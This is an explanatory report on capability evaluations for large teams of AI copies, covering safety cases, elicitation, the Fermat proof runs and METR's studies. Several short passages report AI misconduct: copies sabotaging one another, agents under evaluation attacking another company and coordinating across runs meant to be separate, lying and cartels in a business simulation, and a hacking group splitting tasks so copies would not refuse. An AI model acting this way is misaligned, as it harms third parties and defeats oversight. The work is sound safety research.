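# Designing capability evaluations for hundreds or thousands of copies of one AI model

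## What does it mean to test a population of copies?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as find security holes in software or plan a laboratory procedure. AI companies and government institutes run these tests before a model is released, and they care most about abilities that could help someone do harm on a large scale. Usually one copy of the model works on a task alone until it succeeds or runs out of time. But anyone who can run the model and pay for enough computing power can run a thousand copies at once and have them work together. Population-scale evaluations, which use hundreds or thousands of copies, are meant to measure how much difference that makes.

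### Copies, agents and orchestration

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called its weights, and a program that uses them to produce text. Many computers can run the same weights at the same time. A copy is one running instance of the model with its own context, which is the instructions it has received and everything it has read and written since. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge and skills and differ only in their contexts. A copy that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, is an agent. The software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions is the harness. When the model writes a command, the harness executes it and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the result and writes its next command, and this repeats until the agent finishes the job or uses up its budget.

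Orchestration is the set of rules and software that divides work among copies, passes messages between them and combines their results. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to plan a family reunion for sixty people in another city. One copy leads and sends a second to look for halls, a third to compare trains and flights, and a fourth to collect prices from caterers. Each helper works in its own context and sends back a short report. The lead finds that the cheapest hall forbids outside caterers, sends a helper back to look again, and then writes the plan.

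Some products already ran multiple copies of a model in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) mentions Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which hands subtasks to subagents, and Grok 4 Heavy, in which several agents work in parallel on the same task. Copies are independent if they work in parallel and exchange nothing, and they form a coordinated team if they share information or divide the work. Teams have since grown much larger. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a run in which one lead and 999 helpers reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

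### Safety cases and inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to advanced AI, with the developer arguing that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period of use is below a threshold such as 0.1%.

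They sort the arguments into four categories, illustrated by a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service vouches for it (deference). An inability argument is the claim that the system is not capable enough to cause the harm, whatever safeguards surround it. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) call this the simplest and best understood of the arguments and observe that developers at the time largely relied on it, openly or tacitly.

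In such an argument, a red team (people playing the attackers) first lists the ways someone could use the system to cause the harm. Testing these directly would be reckless, so the team designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the real thing. The developer then shows that the system fails the proxy tasks, even after extra training on examples of how to do them. Clymer and colleagues add three premises, which are that the extra training reliably brings out the ability if it exists, that the system will stay incapable while it is in use, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the attackers it stands in for.

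The template by Goemans and colleagues applies this to cyberattacks. In one of its scenarios, a person without security training uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a practice system to find a hidden string. The developer claims that the model does not make the untrained person as capable as a cybersecurity apprentice.

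Engineers from older safety fields have objected to this way of arguing. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers argue from a failure to find problems in a finished model, whereas an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. The objection is especially serious for inability arguments, which rely almost entirely on test results. If the tests miss something, the rest of the argument is unlikely to make up for it.

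### Why a failed test needs elicitation

Evaluators can show fairly easily that a model has an ability by having it perform the task. Showing that it lacks one is harder, since a failure may come from a bad prompt or a missing tool. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance, and a failed test is evidence of inability only if that effort was serious. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

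Goemans and colleagues include in their template an explicit claim that the model was not underelicited. They divide it into two sub-claims because it can fail in two ways. The testers may not have tried hard enough to draw out the model's capabilities, or the model may have underperformed on purpose (sandbagging).

The AI Security Institute's list of elicitation techniques includes generating many answers and keeping the best one, and having several instances of the model criticise one another's work. Running more copies is therefore already an ordinary way to elicit a model's capabilities, and an evaluator who tests only one copy leaves out a known way to raise the score.

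Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats elicitation as a procedure for finding an upper bound on performance. When the danger is human misuse, the red team stands in for the attackers, and the bound depends on whether it has at least their labour and skill. The paper's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. For populations of copies, the comparison must also include computing power. A red team that can run ten copies is a poor stand-in for an attacker who can run a thousand, however skilled its members are. How much elicitation is enough therefore depends on which attacker the safety case is about.

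### From one copy to a thousand

An inability argument concludes that an AI system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting. Clymer and colleagues explicitly include settings in which the AI systems run on unmonitored servers with substantial computing resources. The usual evidence shows only that one copy, with particular tools and a limited amount of time, failed particular tasks. It does not follow that a thousand copies would fail, or that they would succeed.

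*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a property compositional if a system of agents has it whenever every agent in the system has it. Being unable to send anything to the outside world is compositional, at least if the system consists only of the agents, because the system has no connection unless one of its members does. Being unable to lift a piano is not compositional, because several people can lift one together even if none of them can alone. We can infer that a population can't do something from tests of a single copy only if that inability is compositional, and nothing guarantees that it is. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, gives dangerous capabilities as an example of something a group may have even when none of its members does.

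One remedy is to test the whole team as a single, larger agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents in a sandbox, set up as the organisation will deploy them, and letting them interact over many rounds. This is sound advice for a company that knows what it will deploy, but an inability argument has to cover other set-ups too, because an attacker who controls the model also chooses how many copies to run and how to organise them.

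In 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that standard capability tests may become impractical for thousands of systems. They suggested measuring how the quality of the systems' bioweapons research changes as their number rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. Developers have been slow to take this up. In August 2026, Anderson found only two multi-agent evaluations in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models: some basic capability tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and a business simulation in which agents compete. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 covers teams of one to a hundred agents on 24-hour tasks, with scores that rise by less and less as the teams grow.

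### Three ways in which numbers can help

**More attempts.** Suppose a copy manages to break into a certain practice system once in a thousand tries. An evaluator who runs ten trials will see ten failures 99 times out of 100, and may well conclude that the model cannot do it. But if each copy succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ independent copies succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

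For $p = 0.001$ and $n = 1000$, this is about 63%. It is higher than $p$ only because there are more draws, since each copy is no more capable than before.

This effect requires someone or something that can recognise the successful attempt among the 999 failures, which is easy for a break-in and hard for a research plan. It also requires $p$ to be above zero for the task. If the model never tries the approach that works, a thousand attempts will not find it. Copies of one model often do the same thing in the same situation. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started work together on a game picked the same name for their branch of the code.

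**Division of a large job.** Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that can compile the Linux kernel. (This was a team of 16, not 2,000, because team size is the number of copies active at once.) A program of that size can't come from one lucky attempt. The work has to be split into parts that fit together, each small enough for an agent to handle within its context and time limits. In principle, one copy might do the whole job in sequence, given enough time. Dividing the work mainly makes it faster, and speed can decide whether an attack succeeds, since parallel work lets an attacker take more actions before the defenders respond.

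Copies can **exchange findings**, so that one copy uses what another has learned. In a 2026 incident that Anderson recounts, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked another company, Hugging Face, and coordinated through a hidden message board. Agents used exploits that others had posted, and Anderson thinks the attack might otherwise have failed. This is an inference from OpenAI's public account, and many details of the incident remain unclear.

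Copies of one model start out identical, but they come to have things to tell one another as they work, because each reads different files and runs into different dead ends. They can also develop different specialities. When Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions to look for software vulnerabilities, and a forum on which to coordinate, the agents built themselves tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of search. Arguments for the power of groups often start from such differences between members. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), for instance, describes general intelligence arising from agents with complementary skills.

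The gain from more attempts is the easiest of the three effects to evaluate, because an evaluator can calculate it from single-copy trials, given enough trials to estimate a small $p$. Gains from division or exchange depend on how the copies interact, which single-copy trials can't measure.

### What a configuration is

The configuration of a trial is its full set-up, including the number of copies, how they are organised, which tools they have, how many tokens each may use (words or pieces of words, the units in which models read and write) and how much clock time the whole team gets. Tokens and time need separate limits because a thousand copies working in parallel can process a billion tokens about a thousand times faster than one copy can.

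*Agensh* (2026) shows how much depends on these settings. The experiments used one model, GPT-5.6-sol, in one harness, with a six-hour limit. On five programming tasks, a single agent passed an average of 19.31% of the tests, eight agents 20.68%, 32 agents 26.52% and 128 agents 28.78%. On one of the tasks, pandoc, the experiments went up to 1,024 agents, and the pass rate rose from 33.89% for one agent to 55.06%. Because the limit was on time, not tokens, larger teams could also process more text, so the figures do not show that the number of agents alone caused the improvement.

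Whether a model is judged unable to do a task may depend on how many copies are tested and how long they run. Suppose a safety case set the danger threshold at a 30% pass rate on pandoc. After one hour, teams of 32 and 128 agents had crossed it, but the team of eight and the single agent had not. The team of eight crossed it at 90 minutes. The single agent was still below it after two hours but above it when it finished at six hours.

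So the claim "the model cannot do this task" is neither true nor false until we specify the maximum number of copies, how they are organised, which tools they have, how many tokens each copy can use and how much time they get. The model's capability is better treated as a function of this configuration than as a single number. An inability argument has to show that capability stays below the danger threshold in every configuration the attacker could use.

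### What a team can do and what it tends to do

Much of the research on groups of AI agents concerns their behaviour: whether they collude, fight or lead one another into error. Clymer and colleagues distinguish this from capability. They propose that developers first estimate whether many systems together could carry out a harmful strategy, and then separately predict whether they would.

*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, by Shen, Zhu and colleagues, contains findings about both capability and propensity. In one scenario, a bank asked for ways to earn more from consumer loans. A single agent declined to target the most profitable customers, saying this would be predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. A team of agents running the same model drew up a plan to find borrowers in low-income areas and keep refinancing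 their loans. The team scored higher than the single agent for business success, which is at least partly a finding about capability. It also scored lower for ethics, but that is a finding about propensity, which a population-scale capability evaluation does not try to measure.

Propensity can still distort the measurement. Anthropic told three copies of a model to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts to kill each other's processes. A team that behaves like this during a capability test will get a low score, which is poor evidence of what the same copies could do under better instructions. In an inability argument, such a result counts as a failure of elicitation, so the evaluator has to fix the set-up and run the trial again.

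## What have large teams of copies been tested on so far?

Most of the public evidence about large teams comes from demonstrations, in which a developer shows that many copies can finish a very large job together. The biggest is a mathematical proof. Developers have also reported a few multi-agent tests in their system cards, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure how much AI already speeds up research inside one company.

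### Dozens of agents formalise Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026 a team of Claude agents formalised a simplified version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it in Lean, a language a computer can check. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising a proof is slow because every step must be written out in Lean, whereas proofs written for people skip obvious steps and cite centuries of earlier results. Mathematicians have formalised only a small part of their subject. According to Anthropic's announcement, people expected the job to take years.

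The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page from Columbia University, adds that the agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated one another's work. Still, about 7% of the finished proof, excluding boilerplate, comes from these attempts. An evaluator who had stopped after them would have recorded that the model could not formalise the theorem.

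A new harness, built around a platform called Prove2Me, changed the outcome. The platform keeps a graph of mathematical statements. Suppose an agent has to prove statement A and sees that A would follow from B and C. It writes a proof of A that assumes B and C, and adds B and C to the graph as open statements. Two other agents can then work on B and C at the same time, and either can split its statement again. Once agents have proved every statement A depends on, the platform marks A as proved.

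The graph shows agents which statements are ready to work on, so they do not have to remember the state of the project. Each statement and its proof have their own files, so many agents can work without editing the same file. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, which agents can search to check whether another agent has already proved something. DAPLab (2026) calls the single tree of linked statements the key idea of the platform.

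Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the successful run began in the early hours of 7 August and ended at 10 pm on 17 August. The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day, more than 10,000 by the sixth, and about 30,300 by the end. The final proof uses 29,511 of them. The agents wrote about 6 billion output tokens and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

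Lean rejects incorrect proofs, but it doesn't detect that a statement is false, so an agent could spend days trying to prove a false one. To prevent this, other agents usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. But on the last morning, one agent admitted that it had approved a false lemma (a smaller result used as a step in a larger proof) after arguing a case that it should have computed. A second agent did the computation and found a counterexample before anyone had built on the lemma.

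The agents were poor at estimating how long their own work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, they wrote in their shared plan that the rest of one major part, a theorem of Barry Mazur's, would take "1–3 weeks". They finished it that evening. On the tenth day, an agent took a little over two hours to complete a step that the team had expected to take weeks. This was mostly because a proof the agent had already written contained the difficult part in another form. These cases are a reason to be cautious about stopping a long trial because the remaining work looks too large.

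Two of the deepest parts of the proof remained unproved until the end. When an agent proved the last open statement at 10 pm on the eleventh day, the statements that depended on it were proved within seconds, including the theorem itself. On a pass-or-fail measure, the team would have scored zero for almost all eleven days. The running count of proved theorems was a better but imperfect guide to its progress, because the agents could not know how many theorems they would need.

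People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem but no other Lean and no mathematics. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who ran the project, occasionally told the agents what to do first, for example by saying that one result sounded like a high priority. Prove2Me checks statements one at a time, so Anthropic rechecked the whole proof after the run, and two independent checking programs confirmed it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had started a community project in 2024 to formalise the theorem, congratulated the company in Xena's *FLT* (2026). He noted that the theorem was the last open item on a well-known list of 100 formalisation challenges, which mathematicians had been working through for 20 years.

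### A thousand agents repeat the proof

In November Martin reported a second run, this time with 1,000 agents and without Prove2Me. The aim was to see whether a team could produce the proof with general-purpose tools and no researcher directing the work.

Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with a command line, a file editor, Lean and Mathlib, but no internet access. Separate machines were necessary because a single shared one reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because the shared machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. The results of those runs would have reflected the machine's limits more than the model's ability.

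The agents shared their work through a Git repository and an SQL database. Git is a standard tool for combining changes that many programmers make to the same code. Each agent worked on its own branch and asked to merge finished proofs into the main branch, where a grading program checked them. The agents used the database to claim tasks, leave notes and log what they had finished. The researchers chose a database partly because it can handle 1,000 agents writing at once, and partly because Claude already knows how to use one.

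The prompt listed 60 statements to prove, the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it, each with a one-line description. The agents also received the definitions these statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 lemmas that the August team had proved. One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. The prompt told the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to wait for assignments and ask about anything they did not understand. While the team worked, the lead also received 19 automatic messages that gave the time left and urged it to carry on.

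A classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. The team finished in 28.7 hours. It wrote a third as many output tokens as the August team, and its proof was a seventh as long.

### Why the two runs do not show what the extra copies contributed

It is tempting to read these results as a comparison between dozens of agents and a thousand. But almost everything else changed as well.

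| | August run | 1,000-agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Internal research model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Team | Dozens of agents | One lead and 999 helpers |
| Coordination | Prove2Me's graph of statements | Git and a shared database |
| Supplied mathematics | The theorem's statement; existing public libraries | 60 statements with their definitions, a one-sentence sketch, 47 proved lemmas; Mathlib |
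| Direction during the run | Occasional remarks from people | 19 automatic reminders |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | About 13 million | A little under 2 million |

The difference in models probably matters. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose answers can be checked reliably. Lean proofs are among the easiest tasks to check. But METR based its judgement mainly on a competition to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and on information from Anthropic, so we can't infer from it how much faster the newer model would be at formalising mathematics.

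In August the agents had to decide how to divide the problem and then state each piece correctly, and the timeline shows them repeatedly catching false statements. The later team was given 59 milestones and the definitions behind them, so the problem was already divided, though the team still had to fill in everything between the milestones. The August proof had also been public since September, so an evaluator would want to know whether any of it was in the newer model's training data.

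Some arithmetic on the published figures gives a rough idea of where the speed came from. Eleven days is about 264 hours, so the 1,000-agent run was about nine times as fast. The August team wrote about 23 million output tokens an hour, and the team of 1,000 about 70 million. The ninefold speed-up is therefore the product of two roughly threefold changes, one in how much text the job took and one in how fast the team produced it:

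$$\frac{264}{28.7} \approx 9.2 \approx \frac{6\text{ billion}}{2\text{ billion}} \times \frac{70\text{ million per hour}}{23\text{ million per hour}}.$$

A stronger model or the 47 ready-made lemmas could easily explain why the job took less text. Adding agents probably doesn't explain it, since each agent needs instructions and has to report its work to the others. The team grew at least tenfold, if "dozens" means fewer than a hundred, but its writing speed only tripled, so the average agent in the larger team must have written less than a third as much per hour. Perhaps many helpers were waiting for the lead to give them work or for Lean to check their proofs, or perhaps they spent more time reading, which a count of output tokens leaves out.

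A team of 100 agents with the same model and lemmas may well have finished almost as quickly, or they may have taken a week. Finding out would require further runs of the later set-up with only the number of agents changed. The 1,000-agent run does show that a team of this size can stay organised for more than a day with ordinary tools and very little instruction, which was uncertain after the failures in August. An inability argument can therefore no longer rely on the premise that an attacker would need a specialised platform to keep such a team organised.

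### Software projects

The other early tests were in software. Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler as a stress test of what he calls agent teams, in which several instances of Claude work on the same code without active human intervention. The agents wrote the compiler from scratch in the programming language Rust, and it can build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. Building the kernel is a demanding check because the compiler has to handle all of a very large program.

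The 16 agents working on the compiler ran nearly 2,000 sessions, or about 125 each, so the project lasted far longer than any one session. Anything an agent needed to know about earlier work when it started a new session had to be in the shared code and files. The agents that worked on the proof also kept the state of the project outside their own contexts, and the Fermat attempts that lacked a good way to do this failed.

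The compiler run shows that 16 agents were enough, but it had no comparison team, so it doesn't show whether four agents, or one agent given much more time, would have produced an equally good compiler.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the company's models for dangerous abilities, designed an experiment that comes closer to an evaluation. It told several swarms of agents to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each swarm had 12 hours, a shared forum and a code repository, and each agent had its own virtual machine. The researchers varied the number of agents, the model generation and the prompt. The basic prompt told the agents to form teams and work together, while another told them which types of team to form.

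The researchers chose a game because its parts depend heavily on one another and the dependencies change as the project grows, whereas in the same group's search for software vulnerabilities, agents could examine separate pieces of code without much need to communicate. Varying the number of agents, the model and the prompt can in principle show what each contributes, which the two Fermat runs cannot. But the experiment requires a way to score a game, which is much harder than checking a proof or whether a kernel compiles.

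### Multi-agent tests in system cards

Companies publish demonstrations like these in blog posts, choosing both the timing and the tasks. System cards matter more for safety because developers use them to present the evidence behind their decision to release a model. Anderson found only two multi-agent evaluations in system cards and concluded on 26 August 2026 that current evaluations fail to measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do.

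Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a test in which the model searches for information with the help of other models. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 compares ways of working on ProgramBench, a set of programming tasks. A team worked faster than a single agent, but its final result was no better.

That result is compatible with the *Agensh* experiments, in which larger teams passed more tests, because *Agensh* stopped every team after six hours. Under a time limit, a faster team scores higher even if a single agent would have caught up later. If the Opus 4.8 result held for dangerous tasks, extra copies would only make an attacker faster, which still matters when a safety case relies on defenders having time to respond.

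In Vending-Bench Arena, the business simulation that Anderson did count, agents compete, so a high score shows that an agent did well against its rivals but reveals little about what the agents could achieve together. Anderson recounts that after Anthropic had trained Claude to resist hostile agents, the model lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in the simulation. Anthropic removed this training, along with some business-specific training, when it made Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared. These results, the simulation's most striking, are about propensity, so they are of little use in an inability argument.

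Less than a month after Anderson's article, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card that goes much further. Its tests of teams of up to a hundred agents, which *Avalon-M1* describes, come close to what Clymer and colleagues had proposed, but stop at a tenth of the largest number they had in mind. Anderson's judgement was therefore fair for August, apart from the two cards he missed, but it no longer describes the best practice. It still holds for the largest teams, because the 1,000-agent proof was published in an engineering blog post and proving theorems is not a proxy task for any catastrophe.

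Evaluators have sometimes tested teams by accident. Anderson describes a case that the UK AI Security Institute announced in August 2026, in which instances of Claude Mythos 5 coordinated with agents in other evaluation runs through public code repositories, although the evaluators had intended the runs to be separate. The instances also used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. When this happens, a score recorded for one copy may partly reflect the work of several, so evaluators can no longer rely on it as a baseline for measuring a team.

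In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had also used a team of Claude copies for espionage. The group had Claude break the campaign into subtasks that looked harmless, then passed these to other copies. According to Anderson, the main benefit was that each copy agreed to work it might have refused had it seen the whole plan. Getting around the safeguards this way doesn't show that several copies can do something one cannot. An evaluator could test that separately by giving the whole campaign to a single copy without safeguards.

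### METR's study of research inside Anthropic

AI companies want to know when their models can do AI research, because models that improve their successors could make progress much faster and harder to control. Many copies could also share this work. METR first tested for this ability in the usual way. In June 2026 it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper bound on what the model could do (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, but it sometimes misread complicated instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR could not establish an upper bound and said it would need more hard tasks to get one from testing alone.

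An inability argument depends on such a bound. If a single model already does too well on the hardest tasks available, those tasks will be no better at bounding what a team of a thousand can do. The problem has persisted, and the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

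METR came to rely more on evidence other than its own tests. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran only a few tests and drew mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) focused on whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. For Mythos 5.2, METR again combined tests with information from the company, and concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

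A much larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed in November. METR studied Anthropic itself to see whether its research had sped up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

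The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it.

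METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of this acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and thought that other causes had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

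There are good reasons to treat the headline figure with caution. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure was lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, but much of research is deciding which task to do. Outsiders also cannot fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

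An observational study like METR's still has advantages over a trial. The evaluators can look at real research instead of inventing a task that resembles it. They also don't have to guess the best way to organise the copies, because the company's staff have strong reasons to find ways that work and can adjust them every day. If coordination problems cancel out the benefit of running many copies, that will show up as slower progress. METR's study is better evidence of whether AI is speeding up research at this company than any score on a set of tasks.

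It has already been useful for judging risk. METR used the same access to write its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. Testing a single copy on a set of research tasks could hardly have supported a conclusion of that kind.

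But the study measured a whole company, with its human researchers, its computers and several models in use at once. Its results therefore don't show how much of the acceleration came from running more copies rather than from better models, or what the copies would have achieved without the people directing them. The study also covers Anthropic's use of AI only up to October 2026. A company that organises its agents better a month later, or gives them ten times as much computing power, may get a very different result from the same model.

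Anthropic's researchers work with AI every day and keep records that METR could examine, but most dangerous capabilities have no comparable use to observe. For example, no responsible organisation uses AI to attack power grids, and nobody should wait for data from criminal attacks. To find out whether a thousand copies could carry out such an attack, evaluators still have to build safe proxy tasks and run a thousand copies on them.

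## How can a trial separate more copies from more compute?

A thousand copies working for a day process about a thousand times as many tokens as one copy does in that time. If they succeed where the one copy failed, the cause may be the number of copies or the extra compute. The same uncertainty applies to the larger teams in the *Agensh* experiments. If the cause is compute, evaluators can give one copy much more of it and learn most of what they would from a large team, without building any orchestration. If the number of copies matters in itself, they have to run the team.

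Studies of small groups show how easily the effects of more copies and more compute get confused. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies of communicating copies. In 123 comparisons, the group beat one copy that answered once. In 53 of these, the lead disappeared when the group was compared with several independent answers, usually combined by majority vote. In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single copy was right 67.0% of the time and five copies that debated were right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote on the answers those five had written before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, although the debate used more compute. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so such cases may be rarer in the wider literature.

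### How far one copy gets with a larger budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much a single agent gains from more tokens. Its paper *More compute, more capability* plots performance against the resources used, in what it calls capability curves. Models solved about 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some of these tasks took up to 50 million. No model could complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

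AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models on cyber tasks, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Suppose an evaluator gave one copy 2.5 million tokens and compared it with a team of twenty copies that had 2.5 million each, and the team reached a horizon of 14 hours. This sevenfold gain would not show a benefit from teamwork, because one copy given the team's total of 50 million tokens also reaches about 14 hours.

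Newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones do. Over the past year, the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper when AISI measured it at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. An evaluator who keeps using last year's budget for a single copy will underestimate each new model by more, and will wrongly credit more of the team's advantage to the extra copies. But on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

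If a curve is still rising when the test stops, the last score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, so it can't show that the model is unable to do something, which requires an upper bound. AISI's sweeps are a reason to extend the single-copy curve as far as possible before drawing conclusions about teams, especially on long tasks, which need more tokens.

### Three arms with the same total budget

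The basic design fixes a total budget of $B$ tokens and spends it in three ways. In the **long run**, one copy gets all of it. In the **independent arm**, $n$ copies get $B/n$ tokens each and exchange nothing, and a verifier (a program, person or model that decides whether a result is correct) picks the best result. In the **team arm**, $n$ copies share $B$ tokens and may communicate and divide the work, but everything they write to and read from one another comes out of the same budget. If $S$ is the score of each arm, then

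$$S_{\text{team}}-S_{\text{long}}=(S_{\text{ind}}-S_{\text{long}})+(S_{\text{team}}-S_{\text{ind}}).$$

The left side is the whole benefit of using many copies on a given budget. The difference $S_{\text{ind}}-S_{\text{long}}$ measures how much better the model does with many short attempts than with one long one. The difference $S_{\text{team}}-S_{\text{ind}}$ measures what the copies gain from working together, with coordination counted against the budget. An evaluator can add a fourth arm, in which each copy receives its own part of the job but no messages, to find how much of that gain comes from dividing the work and how much from exchanging findings.

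*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this design on a small scale. Agents had to write a program that sorts the nodes of a network into categories, and the programs were scored from 0 to 100. One agent working for 12 hours scored 52.7 on average. The better of two independent agents working for 6 hours each scored 57.6, and a team of two working for 6 hours scored 57.4. Without the independent pair, the team's 4.7-point gain over the single agent would have looked like the result of teamwork, when all of it came from having a second attempt.

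The result was different with ten agents. On the same task, a team of ten averaged 79.0, while the best of ten independent agents averaged 69.1, with each agent working for 12 hours. Teams of ten also won on eight of the study's twelve tasks. But the comparison doesn't include one agent working alone for 120 hours, the team's total working time. Wang and colleagues also matched the arms by agent-hours, not tokens, and took the 6-hour scores from agents that expected to work for 12 hours.

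A single large team can be at a disadvantage against independent copies because it gets only one try, while the copies are scored on the best of many. Wang and colleagues compared one team of a hundred agents with ten teams of ten on four tasks, counting only the best small team's result. The best small team won on all four, by 8% to 30%. They ran the hundred-agent team only once or twice per task, so the size of the gap is uncertain. An evaluator who finds that one big team does no better than independent copies should try several smaller teams before concluding that teamwork doesn't help.

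### When many short attempts beat one long one

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between the long run and the independent arm on five benchmarks. It uses existing runs of six models to calculate how often at least one attempt would have succeeded if the same total budget had been spent on one, two, five or ten attempts. The scores below are averages over the models at the largest budget.

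| Benchmark | One long attempt | Best of ten short attempts | Total tokens at which ten attempts pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
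| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

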